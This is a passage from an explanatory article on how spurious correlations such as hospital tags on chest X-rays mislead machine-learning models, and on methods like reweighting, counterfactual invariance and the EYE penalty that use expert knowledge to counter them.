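# Using expert knowledge to remove spurious correlations from machine-learning models

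## How a model comes to rely on a factor that should not matter

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between some factor and the outcome that a model should not rely on, because it may not hold elsewhere. A common example is a model that is meant to detect disease in chest X-rays but picks up on marks that reveal which hospital took the image. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe the problem as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", so someone has to judge which factors those are. People who know a field can often name them, and researchers have developed several ways of building that knowledge into a model. This knowledge is needed because a model can learn to rely on such factors even when training works as intended.

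In supervised training, a program receives many examples, each consisting of an input (say, an X-ray) and a known outcome, also called the label (sick or healthy). It then adjusts the parameters of a model until the model's predictions match the outcomes as well as they can. A feature is any property of the input that could inform the prediction: a shadow in the lung, the overall brightness, a letter in the corner of the film. A core feature is one that bears on the outcome itself, like the shadow. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters θ with the lowest average error over the n training examples:

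$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its outcome, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish the shadow from the letter, so the model can use any feature that lowers the average loss.

Developers then check the model on images they held back from training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this check assumes the held-back images resemble those the model will process in a clinic, and often they don't. A team might train a model on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then use it in hospitals with ordinary scanners and patients of all ages. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use is called a distribution shift.

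### A thousand X-rays and a hospital tag

Suppose a team has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. A hospital's tag appears on 90% of the sick patients' images and on 10% of the healthy patients' images. There is also a real sign of disease in the lung, which points to the right answer in 80% of each class, so it shows up in 400 of the sick and 100 of the healthy. Within each class the tag and the sign are independent: knowing that a sick patient's image carries the tag tells you nothing more about whether it shows the sign. The counts come out like this:

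| Tag | Lung sign | Sick | Healthy | Log-odds of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 360 | 10 | +3.58 |
| present | absent | 90 | 40 | +0.81 |
| absent | present | 40 | 90 | −0.81 |
| absent | absent | 10 | 360 | −3.58 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of sick to healthy, so a positive number favours disease. The tag is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and its presence adds ln 9 = 2.20; its absence subtracts the same amount. The sign is four times as common among the sick and moves the total by ln 4 = 1.39 either way. Because the two are independent within each class, their contributions simply add up, and whenever they disagree the tag wins by 0.81. The most accurate predictor that anyone could build from these two features therefore calls every tagged patient sick and every untagged patient healthy, whatever the lung looks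 like. (A model that outputs probabilities would still use the sign to adjust its confidence: 97% for a tagged patient with the sign, 69% for one without.)

A rule that predicts illness from the tag alone gets 900 of the 1,000 training images right. The same rule scores 50% in a hospital where patients get the tag at random, and 10% in one where the tag appears on 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A rule that used only the lung sign would score 80% in all three places, but ordinary training favors the tag because it gives higher accuracy on those 1,000 images.

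The tag rule already fails on whole groups of patients in the original thousand images, though its average accuracy does not show this. The images fall into four groups by outcome and tag. The rule is right about all 450 sick patients with a tag and all 450 healthy patients without one, but wrong about all 50 sick patients without a tag and all 50 healthy patients with one. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero, compared with 80% for the lung sign.

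The gaps on real datasets are less extreme but still large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and hair colour was correlated with gender, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On a language task where words like "never" tended to accompany contradictions, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. The Waterbirds figures should be read with a little caution because three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally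 Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) links this error to lower worst-group scores on the original dataset.

In the X-ray example, the model relies on the tag because the tag is the better predictor. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also describes a simplicity bias in neural networks, which tend to learn easily extracted patterns before harder ones and can over-rely on an easy feature even when a harder one would predict more accurately. A printed tag is presumably easier to detect than a faint shadow, so the arithmetic above, if anything, understates how strongly a model would favor the tag.

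### Where the link comes from, and why more data leaves it in place

A tag and a disease can be correlated even though neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that can produce such a correlation. One is confounding, in which a common cause influences both the factor and the outcome. For example, if people in an industrial district have more lung disease and also go to the nearest hospital, whose technicians use the tag, then tag and disease are correlated because both depend on where patients live. The other mechanism is selection, in which the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on both the factor and the outcome. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews but most romantic comedies do, genre and rating are correlated in the dataset even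 if they are unrelated among films in general.

Selection alone can produce the correlation in the X-ray example. Suppose half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones carry the tag. If a collector keeps nine in ten of the tagged sick and the untagged healthy, but only one in ten of everyone else, the tag ends up on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in the dataset. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) observed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many published models had trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Every systematic difference between the two sources, including the style of the lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

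Both mechanisms can change from place to place while the biology stays the same, so a distribution shift breaks these links but tends to leave the core features predictive. This is also why a bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem. If the team in the example collects a million X-rays in the same way, the tag still appears on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and its log-odds are still 2.20, with less uncertainty around the estimate. More data reduces random error, but the tag's advantage isn't random error. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), an analysis of dataset bias in medical imaging, similarly notes that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its biased training data, would still reflect the bias.

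Adding images from hospitals where the tag and the disease are unrelated would weaken the link between them in the training data. But such images have to exist, and someone has to know which ones to look for. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that fully balanced data are often too expensive or infeasible to collect.

### A case from 2018: pneumonia across three hospital systems

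The tag example simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained neural networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.

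The network trained on both sites scored 0.931 on new images from those sites and 0.815 in Indiana. Part of the higher score had little to do with the patients' lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the same test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's images separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

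These comparisons leave open whether something else about the hospitals was responsible, so the researchers also ran a controlled version. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each site, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the sites. With 5% at both sites, the network scored almost the same on the two sites (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two sites and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger the link between hospital and disease, the better the network scored on the two sites. The widening gap is solid evidence, but the fall in Indiana itself is less certain, because the Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap.

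Zech and colleagues found that a network responded to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but this network was separate from their pneumonia models and had been trained to identify the hospital. Later accounts sometimes simplify this finding. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, cite it as showing that pneumonia models often depend on metal tokens in the image. The hospital network was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and it hardly needed the token. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. If an expert had flagged the token and had it painted over, most of the information that identified the hospital would have remained.

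More direct evidence about markers comes from DeGrave and colleagues, whose networks did predict disease. They swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, and each prediction shifted towards the diagnosis of the image the new marker came from. The shift was much larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. These networks are now old, but a chest X-ray paper from August 2026, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, still treats high accuracy based on the wrong cues as a major worry.

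### Correcting the model without naming the factor

Some methods come fairly close to finding and removing the offending factor by themselves. One is Just Train Twice, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) summarise in their survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. It first trains a simple model in the ordinary way, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that model got wrong. In the X-ray example, the first model relies on the tag and gets 100 images wrong, the 50 untagged sick and the 50 tagged healthy. If each of those images counts nine times, the tag is as common among the healthy as among the sick, and only the lung sign still separates the two groups.

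Just Train Twice works well on Waterbirds. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for this method, compared with 91.4% for one that uses the group label of every training image. However, Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings, so someone must first identify the factor.

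A more fundamental problem is that Just Train Twice assumes the first model relied on the wrong feature. If the 90% feature in the table of counts were a genuine lesion and the 80% feature a scanner artefact, the numbers would be the same. The method would therefore follow the same steps, but it would remove the lesion and keep the artefact.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *ZIN*. When data come from several environments (hospitals, for example) and nobody has recorded which example came from where, there is always another account of how the data arose that fits them equally well but separates core from spurious features differently. They also demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in red or green. In the training data, colour matched the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Shape was the core feature in one version of the task and colour in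 the other, and the test images reversed the link between the spurious feature and the label. Two of the methods they tried, EIIL and Learning from Failure, try to correct for the spurious factor without being told the factor or the environments. The last row of the table is invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across environments and must be given the environment of each image.

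| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without outside information does tolerably on one task and badly on the other, and its built-in assumption determines which. The only method that copes with both had extra information. Such information could be a record of where each image came from, or an expert's statement that a certain factor should not matter.

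*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a method for cases where no expert annotation is available. It trains a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to its predecessors. These models may be about equally accurate for different reasons, and a domain expert then has to pick one. The paper also recalls a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. A doctor would want a model to consider asthma, and the pattern in the records was real. It arose because patients with asthma had received better care from the start, so recognising it as misleading took someone who knew how the hospital treated them.

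## What an expert asserts by calling a factor unimportant

An expert who says that a factor should not matter may mean that it has no causal effect on the outcome, that its link to the outcome will not hold elsewhere, that it matters only in combination with other features, or that using it is unacceptable even if it predicts well. Researchers have called both a hospital's tag and the word "not" spurious. Training a model to ignore the tag is sensible, but training it to ignore "not" is a mistake because the word matters in combination with others.

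The tag is the clearest example of a factor with no causal effect, since adding a tag to an X-ray or removing one does not change the patient's lungs. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, use cows and camels to illustrate a link that fails elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier trained on them can mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Links that aren't causal often fail elsewhere, but not always. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well indefinitely.

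Some factors, such as the word "not", matter only in context. In a film review, "not" can turn "good" into a complaint and "bad" into faint praise. A model shouldn't classify a review as negative just because it contains "not", but a model that ignored the word would misinterpret both "not good" and "not bad".

Some factors are unacceptable however well they predict. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which targets minority groups more than others, so mentions of those groups are a stable sign of a toxic post. A filter that relies on this sign will also remove harmless posts by and about those groups. More data would not settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a judgement about what the filter should be allowed to do.

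Bell and Wang arrived at a similar division by surveying 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth. They found that researchers who call a correlation spurious rarely examine causation and instead object that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it does not generalise, that a human would not use it, or that it is harmful. The survey does not report how common each objection is. These objections can conflict. A program that screens résumés exactly as human recruiters do would be human-like but harmful, because it would reproduce their prejudices.

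### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues gave the demand that a factor should not matter a precise form, which they call counterfactual invariance. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the flagged factor, and write $X(z)$ for the input that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$ while everything else stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, leaving aside cases of probability zero,

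$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

In the X-ray example, the same patient's images with and without the tag form a counterfactual pair. The most accurate predictor from the table of counts gives a patient with the lung sign a 97% chance of disease if the tag is present and 31% if it is absent, so the predictor is not invariant. A predictor that used only the lung sign would give an 80% chance in both cases.

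The outcome does not appear in this equation. Counterfactual invariance is a property of the model, and whether it makes sense to require it depends on what the expert knows about the world. An employer can require it without any view about causes. Veitch and colleagues note that when $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the condition is equivalent to what fairness researchers call counterfactual fairness.

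A team usually can't check the equation directly, because its data contain only one version of each case. Someone can easily paint out a tag, but nobody can change a review's sentiment while keeping everything else about it the same. In the settings that Veitch and colleagues study, however, invariance implies that the predictions are statistically independent of the factor, either overall or among cases with the same label, depending on how the data arose.

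### Whether the input causes the label or the label the input

Veitch and colleagues distinguish two causal graphs. In one, the input causes the label, as when a model reads a product review and predicts how many people will vote it helpful. People vote after reading, so the text affects the votes. The factor flagged as unimportant is the review's sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

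In the other graph, the label causes the input. For example, a critic's opinion of a film, measured by a star rating, shapes the words of the review. The flagged factor is the film's genre. The chest X-ray also fits this graph, since the disease produces the shadow in the lung.

Either way, the input divides into three parts according to what affects what. The theory doesn't require listing what each part contains, but examples make the division easier to follow.

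| Part of the input | Product review (factor: sentiment; label: helpful votes) | Chest X-ray (factor: tag; label: disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected by the factor | The topic | The lung |
| Affected by the factor, no causal connection to the label | Cheerful wording that helps nobody choose | The tag's pixels |
| Affected by the factor and causally connected to the label | Length and detail | None |

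Length and detail are in the last row because sentiment affects helpfulness through them. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Sentiment may also correlate with helpfulness for a non-causal reason, for instance if books attract kinder reviews than other products and book buyers are quicker to click "helpful". In the film example, an actor's name can belong in the last row. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other kinds, then genre helps predict the rating in reviews that mention him.

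An association between label $Y$ and factor $Z$ is purely spurious, in the terminology of Veitch and colleagues, if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z,$$

where $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part of the input that the factor does not affect. In words, someone who already knows that part, and knows the factor, would learn nothing more about the label from the rest of the input. The tag meets this condition: given the lung and the fact that a tag is present, the tag's pixels add nothing. Sentiment in product reviews does not, because length would still help to predict the votes.

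This affects whether a model loses useful information when it is made invariant to a factor. Invariance to the tag removes only information that could mislead the model in another hospital, but a model that is invariant to sentiment also has to ignore length, even if longer reviews are more helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide, for each use, whether such a dependence counts as spurious.

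### Why correlations alone do not identify the harmful factors

A team could try to avoid these judgements by searching its data for suspicious correlations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a criterion that would allow this for tasks that require understanding language. It counts every correlation between a single feature, such as a word, and the label as spurious. In their formal setting, each feature is present or absent, the label is 0 or 1, and the criterion requires $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They reason that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic review, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

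Real datasets easily depart from this standard. Suppose the people who collect reviews discard a fraction $r$ of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The positive share of reviews with that word then rises from one half to $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds when $r$ is 0.5, and collecting more reviews the same way does not change it. Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They found that a very large number of words correlated with a label, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on SNLI had learned some of these correlations. When its only input was a single strongly correlated word, it gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than it did for weakly correlated words. On another dataset, RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points.

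Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that such correlations are everywhere and denies that they are all of the same kind. His argument has three premises:

1. In realistic language, nearly every feature correlates with the label.
2. A feature can correlate with the label without having any effect on it.
3. A feature can affect the label without correlating with it.

If this is right, the presence or absence of a correlation doesn't show whether a model may rely on a feature, so someone who knows the task has to decide.

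Eisenstein supports the premises with a toy language. Each sentence names a dish, followed by a linking verb, which may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious" or "the sushi isn't disappointing". Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it. But the grammar produces praise for pizza and complaints about sushi with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and complaints about pizza and praise for sushi with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, and a model could use the word "pizza" to predict praise. Among reviewers with other tastes, $\alpha$ could be negative, and a model that had learned to do this would be wrong most of the time.

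A word can affect sentiment without being correlated with it if negation is perfectly balanced. Suppose half of all praise takes the form "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of all complaints take the form "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". Then "delicious" and "isn't" each appear equally often in praise and in complaints, so neither word alone predicts the sentiment. Yet replacing either word with its opposite reverses the sentiment of any sentence that contains it.

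That balance is also very fragile, which is why Eisenstein expects correlations nearly everywhere. If people negate 10% of their praise and 30% of their complaints, and praise and complaints are equally common, three quarters of the sentences with "isn't" are negative and three quarters of those with "delicious" are positive. This can happen without anyone being biased in any ordinary sense. All three parts of the sentence are uninformative only if $\alpha$ is exactly 0 and people negate exactly half of their praise and half of their complaints. A larger grammar adds more such conditions.

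The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues concede that a system meant to classify real film reviews accurately would benefit from using the word "amazing", but they object to its use when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their criterion is defensible as a standard for building tests of understanding, but it is much too broad as a guide to what should be removed from a working model, since it treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike. Eisenstein would focus on features that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label, which includes "pizza" but not "delicious".

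Eisenstein's advice assumes that non-causal correlations are the most likely to break, because word frequencies vary between settings more than word meanings do. That is plausible as a tendency, though the correlation between tides and moonlight is an exception. He also built the causal structure into his toy language, but he doubts that anyone could write down a complete causal model for real text. He expects experts to supply partial models, such as the rule that swapping the actors named in a film review should not change its sentiment.

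### A director's name and the word "not"

Eisenstein notices a gap in both approaches. Researchers have worried a good deal about models that rely on negation words, but neither approach distinguishes "isn't" from "delicious" in his toy language, because each word affects the sentiment and neither determines it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words with two probabilities borrowed from work on causation. For an example that contains a certain feature and has the label $y$, the probability of necessity is the probability that the label would change if the feature were something else. For an example that lacks the feature and has a different label, the probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would change the label to $y$.

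$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{without}} \neq y \mid F = 1,\ Y = y,\ c\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{with}} = y \mid F = 0,\ Y \neq y,\ c\big)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the text contains the feature and 0 otherwise, $Y$ is the example's actual label, and $c$ is the rest of the text. $Y_{\text{without}}$ is the label the example would have with something else in the feature's place, and $Y_{\text{with}}$ is the label it would have with the feature put in. Averaging each probability over texts gives one value for each pair of feature and label.

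In a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the positive sentiment. The review stays positive if another director's name replaces his, and a hostile review stays hostile if his name is added. The word "not" can play a different role. A sentence saying that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time contradicts one saying that it will not grow. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary for it. But it is far from sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary pair of sentences usually won't make them contradict each other.

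Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. By this definition, both the name and the negation are spurious, and the paper acknowledges that arguably every feature in language is spurious to some degree. The probability of necessity is more useful because it is low for a name that a model should ignore and high for a word that the model has to combine with others.

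These values are averages and may not hold for individual texts. A film's title normally has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it does in a review that calls some other film about as good as *Titanic*. An expert who flags all titles as unimportant is therefore making a claim about most reviews.

To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then labelled the altered texts themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, but enough to distinguish both from 0. The researchers consider the calculation optional, because knowledge of the task is often enough to judge whether a feature is necessary.

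### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether standard corrections work equally well on irrelevant and necessary features. They used MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. The irrelevant feature was the exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the examples, and 90% of those examples had the label "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap, which tends to accompany the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first).

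In one experiment, the researchers split the data by feature, balanced the labels within each part so that the feature no longer predicted the label, then trained on one part and tested on the other. When the feature was exclamation marks, it made little difference which part the model had trained on. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the right answer was entailment. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Recognizing that "the whole week" implies "the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, while recognizing that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing geography. This is a harsh test of balancing, since in practice a team would train on both kinds of pair after balancing the data. But it shows that removing the correlation doesn't by itself teach a model to handle the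 cases it rarely saw.

Another experiment tried to erase the feature from the model's internal representation using iterative null-space projection, which trains a simple classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. Removing the exclamation-mark feature had little effect on accuracy. Removing overlap took about 300 rounds and caused a large drop in accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment. The result for negation was less clear, with accuracy holding up for much longer and then falling suddenly.

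They also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature after various corrections, using a compression score that is higher when recovery is easier. Balancing the data by discarding examples cut the score for the exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed the score for overlap (3.5 to 3.6). This fits the idea that a model still needs overlap after the correlation is removed. But two other corrections, which reduce the influence of examples that are easy for a biased model, left the exclamation marks about as recoverable as before (42.9 and 48.5), so how recoverable a feature remains depends on the correction as well as the feature.

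Necessary features are also harder to test for. A tester can check whether a model relies on a director's name by changing the name and seeing whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't work for "not", because changing that word should change the prediction. The tester can instead keep the feature and change the words around it so that the label changes, but this introduces new features that may be difficult for the model for other reasons. Tests for word overlap gave very different results on HANS, a challenge set in which every pair has complete overlap, and on the high-overlap pairs in MNLI's own evaluation data.

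| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to treat overlap as proof of entailment nearly half the time on HANS, but rarely on comparable MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS pairs without entailment require understanding passive constructions and adverbs like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar. Both models are several generations old, and we can't infer from their scores what a current model would do. But testing a necessary feature without introducing new ones is difficult whatever the model's age.

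### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The asthma case is a harder test of these definitions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. (Ross and colleagues give the outcome as readmission, but it was death.) One of the project's systems learned that asthma lowers the risk. It learned this rule because patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) added in a keynote talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, it found the same pattern.

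Asthma has two causal effects here. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it prompts doctors to treat the patient more aggressively, which makes death less likely. In the records, the second effect is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of patients with asthma die under intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die under their usual care. A model that puts the risk for asthma patients at 6% is accurate for past patients, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can go home. The 46 features in the data cover medical history, the physical examination, laboratory tests and the chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed, so a model cannot separate the two effects.

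Of the four things an expert might mean, the one that comes closest to this case is that the link between asthma and survival will not hold elsewhere. The case is unusual because using the model would itself break the link. A hospital that followed the predictions would send patients with asthma home and so withdraw the care that had kept them alive.

Counterfactual invariance would be the wrong requirement here, because a model that gave the same prediction with and without asthma would miss a real danger. The probability of necessity doesn't help either, because the reversed pattern is partly causal. If asthma came out as necessary for some patients' survival, that would only be because it led to their intensive care.

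A doctor would say that asthma raises a patient's risk. The newer model adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for some pairs of features, so an expert can correct the model by editing any of them. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive. A score of zero stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise identical patient without it. A positive score makes asthma raise the predicted risk, but its size has to come from medical knowledge because the records contain little evidence of how such patients fare without intensive care. The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained this too, but they wanted further investigation before anyone edited those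 scores.

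## How experts find such factors and write them down

Caruana and colleagues could correct their pneumonia model by editing one number, because the model kept a separate score for asthma. A neural network has no such number, so an expert who knows that a hospital's tag should not matter has to write this down in a form that a training program can use. The form affects how much work this takes and what the expert can express.

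| Form | What the expert supplies | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features to ignore | Names of features, once for the whole dataset | Low if the features have names | Factors that move around within the input |
| Annotation mask | An array of zeros and ones for each input | Grows with the number of inputs | Factors with no location, such as blur |
| List of factors known to matter | Names of core features | A session with experts or a search of the literature | Core features that nobody has recognised |
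| Written rule for a class | A short description | A few sentences per class, plus a program to apply them | Knowledge that experts can't put into words |
| Added variable | A likely cause, for each training example, that the data lack | Grows with the number of examples | Causes that occur to nobody |

### Lists and masks of what to ignore

A list works well when the factor has its own place in the data. If a hospital's records have a column for the room number, one instruction to disregard that column covers every patient. In X-rays, the same pixel can show the tag in one image and a rib in the next, so the expert has to make a separate mask for each image, with ones where the content is irrelevant and zeros elsewhere. Ross and colleagues use these masks in a gradient penalty, which discourages the model from responding to the marked pixels.

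A radiologist who needed 30 seconds per image would take about 1,300 hours to mask the 158,323 X-rays that Zech and colleagues gathered. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues consider feedback on individual images too time-consuming for specialists such as doctors.

Lists and masks also require someone to have noticed the factor already. The other forms partly avoid this requirement.

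### Naming the factors that should matter

Doctors can usually name the main risk factors for a disease, even though they may not know every quirk of their hospital's data. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) use a list of such factors in *Learning Credible Models* to choose between correlated features. If two features carry the same information, a model can rely on either without losing accuracy, so the method is designed to favour the one that experts recognise.

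They work with linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their penalty, called EYE (for "expert yielded estimates"), is added to the training loss:

$$\mathrm{EYE} = a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the absolute weights on features outside the experts' list, and $b$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on features in the list. Suppose two features are identical, only one is on the list, and accurate predictions require a total weight of 3 between them. The penalty is 3 if all the weight is on the listed feature, about 3.6 if it is split evenly, and 6 if it is all on the other feature. The lasso, a standard penalty equal to the sum of the absolute weights, is 3 in all three cases, so it doesn't favor the listed feature.

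Doubling all the weights exactly doubles the EYE penalty, so the proportional split between listed and unlisted features that minimises it stays the same. A simpler penalty, using the squares of the listed weights and the absolute values of the others, lacks this property because squares grow quickly. For example, if two weights must total 3, half the square of the listed weight plus the absolute value of the other is smallest when the listed feature gets only 1 and the unlisted one gets 2.

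Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on 143,602 hospital stays, predicting which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, an infection that spreads in hospitals. The records gave 4,739 yes-or-no variables, and infectious-disease specialists identified 264 of them as known risk factors. The researchers measured agreement with the specialists by ranking the variables by the size of their weights and computing average precision, which is 1 if all the known factors come first. EYE scored 0.204 and the lasso 0.032. Their AUCs on a later year of data were similar, at 0.753 and 0.760. A model restricted to the 264 factors reached an AUC of only 0.598, so the specialists' list left out much that helped predict infection.

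The researchers also shuffled the list, as if the specialists had picked variables at random. The AUC barely changed (0.748), while average precision fell to 0.031. They take this as evidence that the penalty tolerates experts' mistakes. It also means that accuracy at the same hospital is a poor guide to whether a list is good. The control was less clear on a second task, predicting deaths in hospital, where average precision was 0.671 with the real list and still 0.589 with a shuffled one.

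### Starting from concepts assumed to be free of the shortcut

None of this work tests what happens when a spurious correlation no longer holds. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) examines this and extends the method to images, where the known factors are not columns in a table. A neural network first identifies known concepts in the image, such as the colour of a bird's beak. A concept bottleneck model, an earlier design, predicts the outcome from these concepts alone. This prevents it from using the shortcut, but also from using any helpful feature that the experts didn't list.

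Wang, Jabbour and colleagues describe such an omission in the diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. If asked what a model should look for in an X-ray, most clinicians would mention overinflated lungs. They would probably not mention a windpipe narrowed from side to side, although it is a relevant sign and an earlier model had learned to use it.

The paper therefore proposes two ways to let other features back in. One way is to fit a model to the concepts, then train a second model on the image to predict the remaining error. This works if the unlisted core features are not correlated with the shortcut, but otherwise the second model can learn the shortcut along with them. The other is to combine the concepts with features that an ordinary network extracts from the image, using the EYE penalty to favour the concepts. The researchers set the penalty as high as they can without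 making the model significantly less accurate than an ordinary one on validation data.

They rely on two assumptions about the concepts:

1. Changing the shortcut would not change the concepts. A different scanner, for example, does not add a bone spur to a knee. This is counterfactual invariance, applied to the concepts.
2. Once the concepts are known, the shortcut says nothing more about the outcome.

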